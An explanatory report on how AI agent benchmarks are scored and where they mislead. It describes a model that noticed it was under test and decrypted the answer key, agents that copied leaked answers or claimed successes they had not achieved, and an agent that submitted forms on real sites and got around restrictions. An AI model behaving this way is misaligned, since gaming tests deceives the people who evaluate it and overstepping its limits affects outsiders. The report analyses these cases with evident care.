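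A Terminal-Bench score means little without the version number. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, as the Terminal-Bench team reported in July. The same model scored 44.5% on version 4.0, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Even if Fable 5 had failed all eight of the removed tasks, their removal would explain at most four points of the increase from version 3.0 to 4.0. The rest must come from the repairs, the new limits, chance or other differences in the setup.

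The team now numbers its versions to show which results can be compared. If the first digit changes, evaluators must run the agents again, but if only the second changes, they can keep the old runs and regrade them. Since version 3.0, the tests have run in a separate container on saved copies of the agent's files, which makes regrading possible and stops agents from tampering with the tests.

### Memory, processor and time

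Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing cluster. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how the two setups enforced the memory and processor capacity that the benchmark recommends for each task. Anthropic's cluster shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's provider allowed brief excesses.

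To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement (*p* < 0.01).

The increase has two causes. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed (*p* = 0.40), because most of the agents that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because the extra resources let agents solve tasks in ways that the limits had ruled out.

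The task bn-fit-modify involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing Python's standard data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any solution code. Others write the mathematics with Python's built-in functions, which takes far less memory. The limit therefore affects which model scores better, although both approaches are reasonable on a machine with enough memory.

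Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models, but did not test other companies' models rigorously. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts at each. The Terminal-Bench experiment does not separate the effect of memory from that of processor capacity, though Anthropic's examples are mostly about memory.

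Processor speed matters most when the test measures running time. In query-optimize, the agent has to speed up a slow database query, and the test compares the query's running time with a threshold. A slow processor or a slow connection to the model also uses up more of the time limit on every task. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly at busy hours, but they did not measure this.

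For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method, running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time, and it used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text models process) as Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic recommends treating leads of less than 3 points with suspicion unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Some developers publish these details. The summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists the conditions for Claude Mythos Preview's score of 82% on version 2.0: five attempts per task, the standard time limits and a memory ceiling of three times the recommended amount.

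### Network access and repeated attempts

Internet access can raise or lower a score. Agents on version 2.0 found task solutions online. The Terminal-Bench team now gives such runs a score of zero and requires a trajectory for every pass on its leaderboard. Since version 3.0, the instructions have included a rule against looking for solutions. The team says this works surprisingly well, but it removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions were public.

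Tasks that rely on the internet can also break. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) mentions a task in the first version that involved downloading a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its bot defences, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team found nine tasks in version 2.0 that had changed because of outside software, and eight whose resource limits were too low for at least one valid solution.

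Repairing these and other faults raised scores by up to 12 points, but Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that the ranking of 19 agents barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). Faulty conditions may therefore distort scores much more than the overall order, though agents with similar scores could still swap ranks.

Averaging several attempts per task makes a score less subject to chance. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 66 tasks. Its score would have a standard deviation of about 6 points with one attempt per task, and under 3 points with five attempts averaged. If the evaluator instead counted a task as solved when any of three attempts succeeded, the agent's expected score would rise from 50% to 87.5%.

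Real agents vary less than this because they solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The variation remained even at the setting meant to make a model's output least random.

### Pass/fail against a graded score

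The query-optimize test measures running time but then discards it, so a query that barely passes gets the same result as one that runs ten times faster. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that this loss of information is a large part of why benchmarks become saturated. They rescored published runs from eight benchmarks to test the idea.

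Dong and colleagues' clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. The official score separates the top ten models into three groups that differ by more than chance. When they counted only whether each model beat the median human contestant, all ten fell into one group, and five models passed 39 of the 40 contests. Giving partial credit to runs that fell short of the median contestant did not separate the models either, because nearly half of all runs beat that contestant and a score capped at the human level gives them all full marks.

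With the contest winner as the standard, the newer models split into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest, so the scores can't distinguish those models from one another. This result applies only to a higher standard on the same tasks. A new version with new tasks, such as Terminal-Bench 3.0, may distinguish models better.

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead. Let *B* be a baseline result, *R* the reference result and *J* the agent's result. An agent that passes the tests gets

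score = log(*J*/*B*) / log(*R*/*B*)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3, and an agent that fails them gets 0. Suppose a query originally takes 80 seconds and the reference solution takes 20. An agent that gets it down to 40 seconds scores 0.5, one that matches the reference scores 1, and one that reaches 5 seconds scores 2. Each halving of the time earns the same credit. The maximum keeps one spectacular result from dominating the average.

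The researchers then reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, changing the tests only to print the quantity they measure. Four models each attempted every task three times in the same scaffold, making 156 runs in total. Pass/fail grading did not distinguish between Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On portfolio-optimization, where all three always passed, Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting code, while the other two models' median solutions were 1.3 times as fast. On pytorch-model-recovery, the median error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60.

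These are large differences between models that look equal, but the graded score did little to rank the models overall. It separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass/fail, and the extra separation disappeared when the researchers looked only at passing runs. The method also applies only to tasks that compare a quantity with a threshold. Version 2.0 has 18 of these among its 89 tasks, and Dong and colleagues found none in their samples from SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks. Even on those tasks, someone who needs a query to finish within a minute may not care whether it takes 5 seconds or 40.

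A pass rate also omits cost, which every task incurs. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 4.0, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 58.2% in a full run that cost about $600, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.9% in one that cost about $6,200. Dong and colleagues favor reporting cost beside the graded score, because a combined figure mostly ranks models by price.

### The same format with scientific work

Terminal-Bench-Science, released in August 2026, keeps the container, the command line and the tests but takes its 70 tasks from scientists' research. In one, the agent uses satellite data to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain. The best model at release, Claude Opus 5, solved 30.0% of the tasks, compared with 53.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Every model the Terminal-Bench team had tested on both Terminal-Bench 3.0 and the science tasks scored more than 10 points lower on the science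 tasks.

Low scores on the science tasks don't show that skill at software work transfers poorly to science, because the team made these tasks hard on purpose. Reviewers looked for tasks that the newest models could not solve easily, and calibrated the set against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Selecting tasks this way lowers those models' scores whatever the subject. A fair test of transfer would need science and software tasks matched for difficulty, for example by how long they take an expert.

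Later results make the fall look even less like a fixed effect of the subject. The science scores below come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, and the others come from its leaderboard for version 4.0.

| Model | Released (2026) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June–July | 37.3% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 53.9% | 30.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | August | 41.8% | 8.1% |
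| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 57.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 58.2% | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 64.8% | 63.3% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the science tasks than on the general ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 did about equally well on both. Reviewers had not used either model to choose the tasks. The newer models may also have improved at science in particular, or benefited from the tasks being public.

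GLM 5.3's results are better evidence of uneven transfer than the overall fall in scores. GLM's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was within the margin of error, but it scored 14 points lower than Sol on the science tasks. The choice of tasks doesn't easily explain this gap, since calibrating them against Sol should have lowered Sol's score more than GLM's.

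## BrowseComp: finding hard-to-locate facts on the open web

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are on the public web but hard to find. Agents have to search the web to do the task, so evaluators can't protect the answers by cutting off internet access. In Terminal-Bench, by contrast, an agent that copies a solution from the internet gets a zero for that run.

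### Questions written backwards from the answer

OpenAI's question writers started with the answer. They picked a person, event or work, gathered facts about it from several pages, and wrote a question that included the facts but left out the name. Each fact might fit thousands of candidates, but together they should fit only one. The writers also checked that a few simple Google searches did not bring up the answer and that OpenAI's models at the time could not find it.

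An invented question in this style might be, "A first novel published between 1985 and 1995 is set during a flood. Its author had worked as a ship's engineer, and the person who translated it into Finnish later served in Finland's parliament. What is the title?" The question writer would start with the novel, say *The Salt Ledger*, and need only a review, an interview with the author and an obituary of the translator to find these clues.

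An agent has to work in the other direction, from the clues to the title. If 50,000 first novels came out in those years and each took a minute to check, checking them all would take about 35 days nonstop. Starting with the rarest clue is better. Few members of Finland's parliament have translated novels, but an official biography may describe this one only as a teacher, so the agent might have to search in Finnish and try several words for "translator" before it finds the obituary. That narrows the search to a handful of translated novels, and the agent can look for an author who worked at sea, perhaps as a "marine engineer" or "second engineer". Once it has the title, it can check every clue in a few minutes. Grading is just as easy, because a model only has to compare the answer with the stored title.

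BrowseComp therefore measures whether an agent keeps searching, rephrases failed queries and combines clues from separate pages. The method has a built-in weakness, because the question writer knows that *The Salt Ledger* fits all the clues but can't be sure that no other novel does. If another novel also fits, the grader will reject it even though it is a correct answer.

BrowseComp leaves out much of what people want from a search agent. Each question is precise and has one short answer, which seldom depends on deciding which of two sources to believe. Someone using a search agent might ask which heat pump to buy without saying how big the house is, get contradictory advice from the manufacturer and an installer, and want a five-page comparison. Every BrowseComp question also has an answer, so an agent never gets credit for reporting that the information isn't public. BrowseComp only requires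 agents to read websites, whereas other benchmarks test whether they can book or buy something on them.

### From 51.5% to 91.5%

OpenAI also had people try the questions without help from AI and let them give up after two hours. They gave up on about 71% of the questions. Their answers to the rest matched the stored answers 86% of the time, so they got about 25% right overall. This score is low partly because the writers aimed for questions that another person could not solve within ten minutes. Errors in the stored answers may also have caused some of the mismatches.

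Models passed that level immediately and have since come close to the maximum score. The recent scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and from Steel.dev, which compiles published results with their setups.

| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to two hours per question | April 2025 | about 25% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | April 2025 | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | 83.7% |
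| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 90.4% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% |

The last four models are within 1.1 percentage points, or 14 questions, of each other. A score near 91% on 1,266 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points, so these results don't reliably rank the models. The companies also choose favourable settings. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level, and Anthropic turned off Claude Opus 4.6's extended reasoning because the model did better on BrowseComp without it.

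The scaffold affects scores more than the differences between the leading models do. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% when several copies worked together, according to Steel.dev. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.0% when the scaffold condensed its earlier work along the way, and 78.6% when the scaffold discarded that work instead. A buyer who runs either model in a simpler setup should expect less than the headline score.

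An outside test supports the general level of the scores. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, tested Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search engine in August 2026 and got 89.0%. The 95% range, 86.2 to 91.3%, includes the 90.8% that Anthropic had reported.

### When the search results include the answer key

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, defines search-time contamination as retrieving clues to an answer from material derived from the test itself. Finding a research paper that prints the question beside the title *The Salt Ledger* would count as contamination, while identifying the title with help from a newspaper article would be ordinary research.

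Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity search agents on benchmarks designed for models without web access. They recorded every page the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets.

| Benchmark | Kind of question | Share of questions with a leaked copy |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 3.4% |
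| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.9–4.2% |

In one example, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the stored answer in a leaked copy and submitted that instead. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did better on the leaked questions than on the rest, but the leaked questions might have been easier. To check, the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Since the leaks affected only 3.4% of the exam, a drop of that size would lower the full score by about half a point, which matters only when two systems are nearly tied.

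The true share of leaked questions is probably higher, because the detector only recognised web addresses containing both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Leaks on other sites may explain the drop, but the filter may also have removed useful pages unrelated to the benchmark.

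In these tests, which Han and colleagues ran in mid-2025, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face. The researchers suspected that the companies' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, a weakness in the tools protected the agents, and better tools would remove that protection.

### Eleven answers from Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6 because an improved detector had found answers that the model took from benchmark materials. The multi-agent version, in which a lead agent divides the research among other agents, had 11 such answers. In nine cases, the agents were searching normally and came across pages that gave the answer. In the other two, the model inferred that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and recovered the answer from material that was public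 but protected against casual reading.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that this happened only after hundreds of ordinary searches had failed. In one case the agents had already processed about 30 million tokens and searched in twelve languages. The question was so oddly specific that the model began to suspect it came from a test. It confirmed one of the two recovered answers with a normal web search and submitted the other directly.

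The model tried the same approach on 16 more tasks and failed. In four cases it abandoned the original search to look for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer. Suspecting a test can therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it, though the model would probably have struggled with these questions anyway.

Anthropic doesn't regard the behaviour as a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search. But the behaviour still makes the score misleading, because BrowseComp is meant to measure how well an agent finds obscure facts, and users' real questions don't have an answer key for it to find.

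The 11 answers amount to 0.87% of the questions. In the single-agent version, the detector found three, or 0.24%. A higher rate with several agents is plausible because searching in parallel lets them visit more pages, which gives them more chances to find a leak. But the counts are small, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time even if both versions were equally prone to the problem.

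Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The multi-agent version got eight right, which lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Even if it had failed all 11, its score would have dropped only to 85.94%.

Anthropic corrected the single-agent score more strictly than the multi-agent score. It marked the three affected single-agent answers wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If Anthropic had also marked all 11 affected multi-agent answers wrong, the multi-agent version's lead would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8.

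This doesn't change the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 could answer well over 80% of the questions. The same 11 answers would matter much more in ranking the top models, where 14 questions separate first place from fourth. The 11 are also only the cases that Anthropic caught, after its original detector had missed them.

### Blocked sites, fixed collections and private questions

Blocking the sites that host the answers takes little effort and leaves the rest of the web open, but it can miss copies of the dataset and questions quoted in papers and blog posts. Anthropic already had a blocklist for BrowseComp when the 11 answers got through. On Humanity's Last Exam, it also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and people check the ones it flagged, but a later detector found three more cases.

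Blocking more sites also makes the test less realistic. Hugging Face, GitHub and research paper archives hold leaked answers, but also documents that a real user would want an agent to read. Limiting the search to pages from before the benchmark's release has the same drawback and depends on websites giving correct dates.

Benchmark designers have tried to keep the answers from spreading. Some require visitors to request access to a dataset, and some add a marker string that lets AI companies recognise the data and leave it out of training. Han and colleagues found that people had uploaded open copies of restricted datasets and, in some cases, removed the marker. They recommend filtering in several layers and publishing logs so that outsiders can look for leaks. However, the logs may contain the questions and answers and become another source of contamination.

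BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, including those needed to answer the 830 questions it takes from BrowseComp. Every system searches the same pages whenever it is tested, and agents can't find answer keys posted elsewhere on the web. Evaluators can also change the search engine while keeping everything else the same. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a newer method that matches texts by meaning, so a good part of a model's score on the live web may depend on its search engine.

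The drawback of a fixed collection is that the agent searches a small set of documents already known to include the ones it needs. It never encounters dead links, paywalls or recently changed pages, and it has far fewer irrelevant pages to sort through. A fixed collection also doesn't stop a model from using answers it learned in training.

Some evidence suggests that simulated search can replace live search in training. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained research agents on local document collections, and these agents did as well as agents trained with live search. However, the researchers had filled those collections with web pages that an agent was likely to look for. The result also doesn't show that a model's score on a fixed collection predicts its score on the live web.

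Private questions are the most realistic of these options because agents can search the live web without finding an answer key. But outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, and writing them is expensive, so private sets tend to be small. With 100 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, but a change in scores from one year to the next may only reflect a difference in difficulty between the old and new questions.

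Private questions in BrowseComp's style would still look like test questions, so an agent could waste time searching for a benchmark that isn't online, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in some of its failed attempts. Questions that resemble ordinary requests would give the agent less reason to suspect a test and would be better evidence of how it performs in real use.

A fixed collection of documents is best for comparing models because it holds everything else constant. Someone choosing a search product needs a test on the live web, with some sites blocked, transcripts checked and at least some unpublished questions.

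### Grading 64 answers instead of one

A BrowseComp answer doesn't show whether the agent understood its evidence or, if the answer is wrong, where the search failed. Benchmarks for longer research tasks try to grade more of the work. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks about industries, each a table with eight rows and eight columns. The rows are usually companies, and the columns are questions about them. The agent fills in all 64 cells, and a model grades each one separately as 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.

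In every table, one column is for a figure that the agent can look up directly, such as the number of cars a company delivered. Most other columns require a calculation. In a task on Chinese electric cars, the agent has to estimate how much of the carmaker BYD's operating profit is exposed to a European Union tariff. The reference solution multiplies about 45,000 cars by an average price of 250,000 yuan, applies the 17% tariff, and divides the resulting 1.9 billion yuan by a group profit of 26 billion. The result is about 7%, and the reference range is 6 to 9%. Under the benchmark's default rule for ranges, an answer of 7 to 10% would earn half credit because it covers only two-thirds of the reference range.

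Other cells have no answer. One is for the profit margin on Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 chip, which the company doesn't disclose. An agent gets full credit for answering "not available" and explaining why, and half credit for giving a wide range with a method of estimation. Any exact figure scores zero. BrowseComp has no equivalent test, although knowing when to stop is an important part of research.

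The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool, scored 33.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 31.8%. The same models had scored 84.4% and 79.3% on BrowseComp, but the systems used different tools and limits on the two benchmarks, so the drop can't be attributed to the questions alone. The 1.6-point lead is also somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.5 graded the answers. It agreed well with human graders on a sample of 200 cells, but it could still slightly favor answers in its own style.

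Grading by cell lets researchers look for the cause of a low score. Xie and colleagues had two people classify 500 failed cells. The four strongest models most often failed by miscalculating after finding the right figures (31%), while the weaker models most often gave an exact number that the evidence didn't support (38%). Only 12 to 14% of the failures occurred because the agent hadn't found an available source.

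The published solutions also let readers check the benchmark, and at least one is wrong. It calculates BYD's gross profit per vehicle from revenue of 602 billion yuan, a margin of 20.2% and 4.27 million vehicles. These inputs give about 28,500 yuan, but the reference answer is 38,200, with a range of 35,000 to 42,000. Xie and colleagues use this cell to illustrate an error by GPT-5.5, which applied the margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan. By their own figures, that error gives about 36,800 yuan, which is inside the range, while the correct result is outside it. One faulty cell out of 6,400 hardly affects the scores, but it appears in an example the researchers chose to explain their method.

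Xie and colleagues conclude that finding information is no longer the bottleneck, but their scores only partly support this. Even on cells that ask for a directly disclosed figure, the nine models averaged 32.8%, compared with 26 to 28% on the other kinds. The time limit may partly explain the low scores. Agents had 30 minutes and 200 tool calls for each table, an average of 28 seconds and about three calls per cell, and any cell they left empty scored zero.

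## WebArena and Online-Mind2Web: completing tasks on websites

WebArena, released in 2023, and Online-Mind2Web, released in 2025, test whether agents can complete tasks on websites, such as ordering a part, booking a table or editing a shop's product page. WebArena uses private copies of websites, while Online-Mind2Web uses the live web. An agent doing this kind of work has to operate filters, date pickers and forms as well as read text, and it may be unable to undo a mistake because its actions change something. An agent looking for a fact, as on BrowseComp, leaves websites unchanged, so a wrong click only wastes time. WebArena and Online-Mind2Web also include tasks that only involve finding something, but the agent has to find it on a particular site.

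### WebArena's copied websites

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena* around working versions of four types of website: an online shop, a Reddit-style forum, the code-hosting service GitLab and the back office of an online store. They added a map and a copy of Wikipedia, filled the sites with data from real ones, and gave the simulated user accounts that had their own history and permissions. They chose the four types by looking through about 200 examples from their own browser histories, which is probably why one of them is for programmers.

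In one WebArena task, the agent plans a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums. It has to find the museums on Wikipedia, work out an efficient route on the map, and write the route to a file in the right GitLab project. The sites run on the evaluators' own machines, so a script can reset them to the same starting state before the next run.

WebArena grades questions differently from tasks that change something on a site. For a question, such as when the user last bought shampoo, the grader compares the agent's reply with a stored answer. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match, looks for certain words, or has GPT-4 judge whether the two mean the same. If the agent has to change something, a short program looks up the result in the site's database or on the page. For example, one task is to ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in New York. The program opens the latest post and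 checks that it is in the "nyc" section and contains "a car in NYC".

The check would fail an acceptable post that asked about "a car in New York City". It would also pass an agent that posted in the wrong section and then posted again in the right one, even if the agent left the first post up.

The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of WebArena's 812 tasks in 2023. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of the 170 tasks they tried. The agent's score depended partly on one line in its instructions, which told it to stop if a task seemed impossible. A few tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish. With this line, GPT-4 recognised 78% of the impossible tasks but also gave up on 54.9% of the possible ones, and scored 11.70%. Without it, GPT-4 recognised 44% of the impossible tasks but scored 14.41%.

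The published rates imply that about 36 of the tasks are impossible. An agent that immediately gave up on every task would therefore score about 4.4%, close to the 5.05% scored by Google's text-bison-001, the weakest model in the comparison.

### Wrong passes and wrong failures

In their 2025 audit of agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found that faults in WebArena's string matching inflated agents' measured performance by 5.2%. The language model that WebArena uses to judge answers also accepted wrong arithmetic, although Zhou and colleagues had found it nearly perfect at recognising equivalent answers.

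Human grading suggests a larger error in the opposite direction. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs graded by people. The success rates on its WebArena runs follow.

| Model | Graded by people | Graded by WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
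| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The two findings are compatible. People agreed with 79% of the rules' passes, so about a fifth were wrong. Averaged over the four models, that is between 5 and 6 wrong passes per 100 tasks, similar to the audit's figure. But in about 18 of every 100 tasks, the rules recorded a failure where people saw a success. The scores here are therefore much too low, although checking only for wrong passes would make them seem too high.

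The errors also affect the ranking. The rules put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, but human reviewers put GPT-4o 9 points ahead. Some of the disagreement may come from lenient reviewers, but strict rules can also reject correct work. In one WebArena task, the agent must display the list of code changes assigned to the user, and the grader accepts only one exact web address. An agent that displays the same list through a different filter fails because the address is different.

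Zhu and colleagues note that WebArena's sites limit how often a user can act, which has stopped agents from finishing tasks, regardless of how the tasks are graded.

Researchers have also made a smaller, quality-controlled version called WebArena-Lite, with 165 tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025), which uses it to test a web agent, justifies the smaller set by saying that many of the original tasks cannot be performed, since people completed only 78%. But that result doesn't show that the tasks were impossible. Zhou and colleagues traced half of the students' failures to misread requests, incomplete answers and unfinished work, and in the rest the students had strayed further from the task. The smaller set also increases the margin of error, which for scores near 50% is almost 8 points with 165 tasks, compared with 3 or 4 points with 812. As with Terminal-Bench, scores on different versions aren't interchangeable.

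### Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks on live sites

The original Mind2Web, also from 2023, used saved copies of web pages. An agent could only follow the path that a person had recorded, because no other pages were saved. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 of its tasks against the live web, 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference solution. They kept or rewrote some of the others, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. The resulting benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites.

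Xue and colleagues were responding to WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites on which several companies had reported high scores. WebVoyager covers only 15 sites, and many of its tasks barely require using those sites. To show this, they built an agent that could only search Google, open a result and look for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. It solved only 3% of the hard tasks in the Online-Mind2Web sample, which take a person at least 11 steps.

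The researchers then ran six agents on all 300 tasks. At least two people graded each run, and a third settled disagreements. The table also shows scores from WebJudge, an automatic grader that the researchers tested with two models.

| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
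| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

Operator and Browser Use both had reported scores close to 90% on WebVoyager, an older benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web their scores were 31 points apart, a large difference that WebVoyager had not shown.

Harder tasks explain only part of the drop. Browser Use's earlier score came from WebVoyager's model judge, which agreed with people on less than 80% of runs and often passed runs in which the agent falsely reported success. Xue and colleagues also started each agent on the right website and told it not to use Google. This isolates skill at using a site, but a real user would have no reason to forbid a search engine.

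Operator's most common mistake, which made up 57.7% of its errors, was to set a filter or sorting option wrongly or not at all. It often missed limits on numbers and dates. Users may not notice such mistakes, because a hotel search with the wrong dates still produces a list of hotels. Operator was also slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it solved and up to 44 minutes on some difficult tasks.

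### How well the automatic judge matches people

WebJudge begins by listing what the task requires, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then rates each screenshot from the run for relevance and keeps the highest-rated ones. A model decides whether the agent succeeded based on these screenshots, the list of requirements and the agent's actions. Filtering the screenshots helps because a run can produce more than 100, which is too many for a model to judge well, and the last one alone doesn't show what happened earlier.

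With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by 3.8 points on average. That is accurate enough to separate the two leading agents from the other four, but less useful for comparing the leaders, because Operator's lead over Claude is 5 points when people judge the runs and 11 when WebJudge does. The choice of judge model matters even more. GPT-4o overrated every agent and o4-mini underrated every agent, and their success rates for Operator differ by 13.5 points.

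WebJudge also ignores the agent's final message, because those messages often contain false claims. An agent that opens the right product page but tells the user the wrong price could pass. The agreement figures don't measure how often this happens, because the human graders also worked from the screenshots and actions.

### Later results

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs agents on several benchmarks under common conditions, tested 12 models on Online-Mind2Web in two scaffolds. GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold came first with 42.3% and cost $171. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use scored 40.0% and cost $1,577. The gap in scores is seven tasks, well within the margin of error, so the ninefold difference in cost is the more useful result. The models all date from August 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the agents of late 2026 perform.

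No model in these runs matched Operator's score of 61.3% from months earlier. Claude 3.7 scored 56.3% with Anthropic's computer-use tools in the first study, but 38 to 39% with Browser Use on the leaderboard. The different scaffold is an obvious possible cause of the gap, though the grading and the websites may also have changed.

Running fewer tasks would make the test cheaper. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) selected a subset of tasks using results from one scaffold, then used that subset to predict results in the other. On Online-Mind2Web, the rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed above 0.90, but the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average for every agent. A subset may therefore be enough to choose between agents, but not to estimate how many tasks one will complete. The rank correlation is also somewhat inflated, because the full score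 includes the subset's runs.

### Choosing between copied and live sites

Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing a benchmark's environment at release rather than relying on websites that keep changing. Xue and colleagues want tests to be as close as possible to real use, which requires live sites. As with BrowseComp and its fixed-collection version, frozen copies are better for comparing agents, while live sites are better for judging how an agent will do in real use. Tasks on live sites can break, and Xue and colleagues promise to replace broken ones with others of similar difficulty. Copied sites don't break in this way, but they gradually become outdated.

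Neither benchmark tests how agents cope with sites that try to block bots. WebArena's copies of sites don't have such defences, and Online-Mind2Web leaves out sites with strong ones because no agent could finish the task. This is sensible for comparing agents fairly, but an agent that scores well may still be unable to buy concert tickets because it can't get past the site's bot check.

Tasks that require a login are easier to set up on copies of websites than on live ones. WebArena can include tasks about "my" last order because its designers created a customer with a purchase history. On a live shop, evaluators would need a real account with real orders, and they would have to restore it after each run. If a task included payment, they would also have to spend real money and then cancel the order or accept the delivery.

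The most serious objection to live testing is that agents can affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or got around restrictions on software and data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations anyway.

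A pass rate can hide this behaviour or even reward it. If an agent gets around a paywall to find the figure a user wanted, a grader that checks only the figure will pass the agent. On a copied site, evaluators can compare the whole database before and after the run to see everything the agent changed, without harming anyone. But an agent can break only the rules that the copy's designers thought to build in, and real websites have many more.

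## τ-bench, BFCL and Toolathlon: calling tools correctly and consistently

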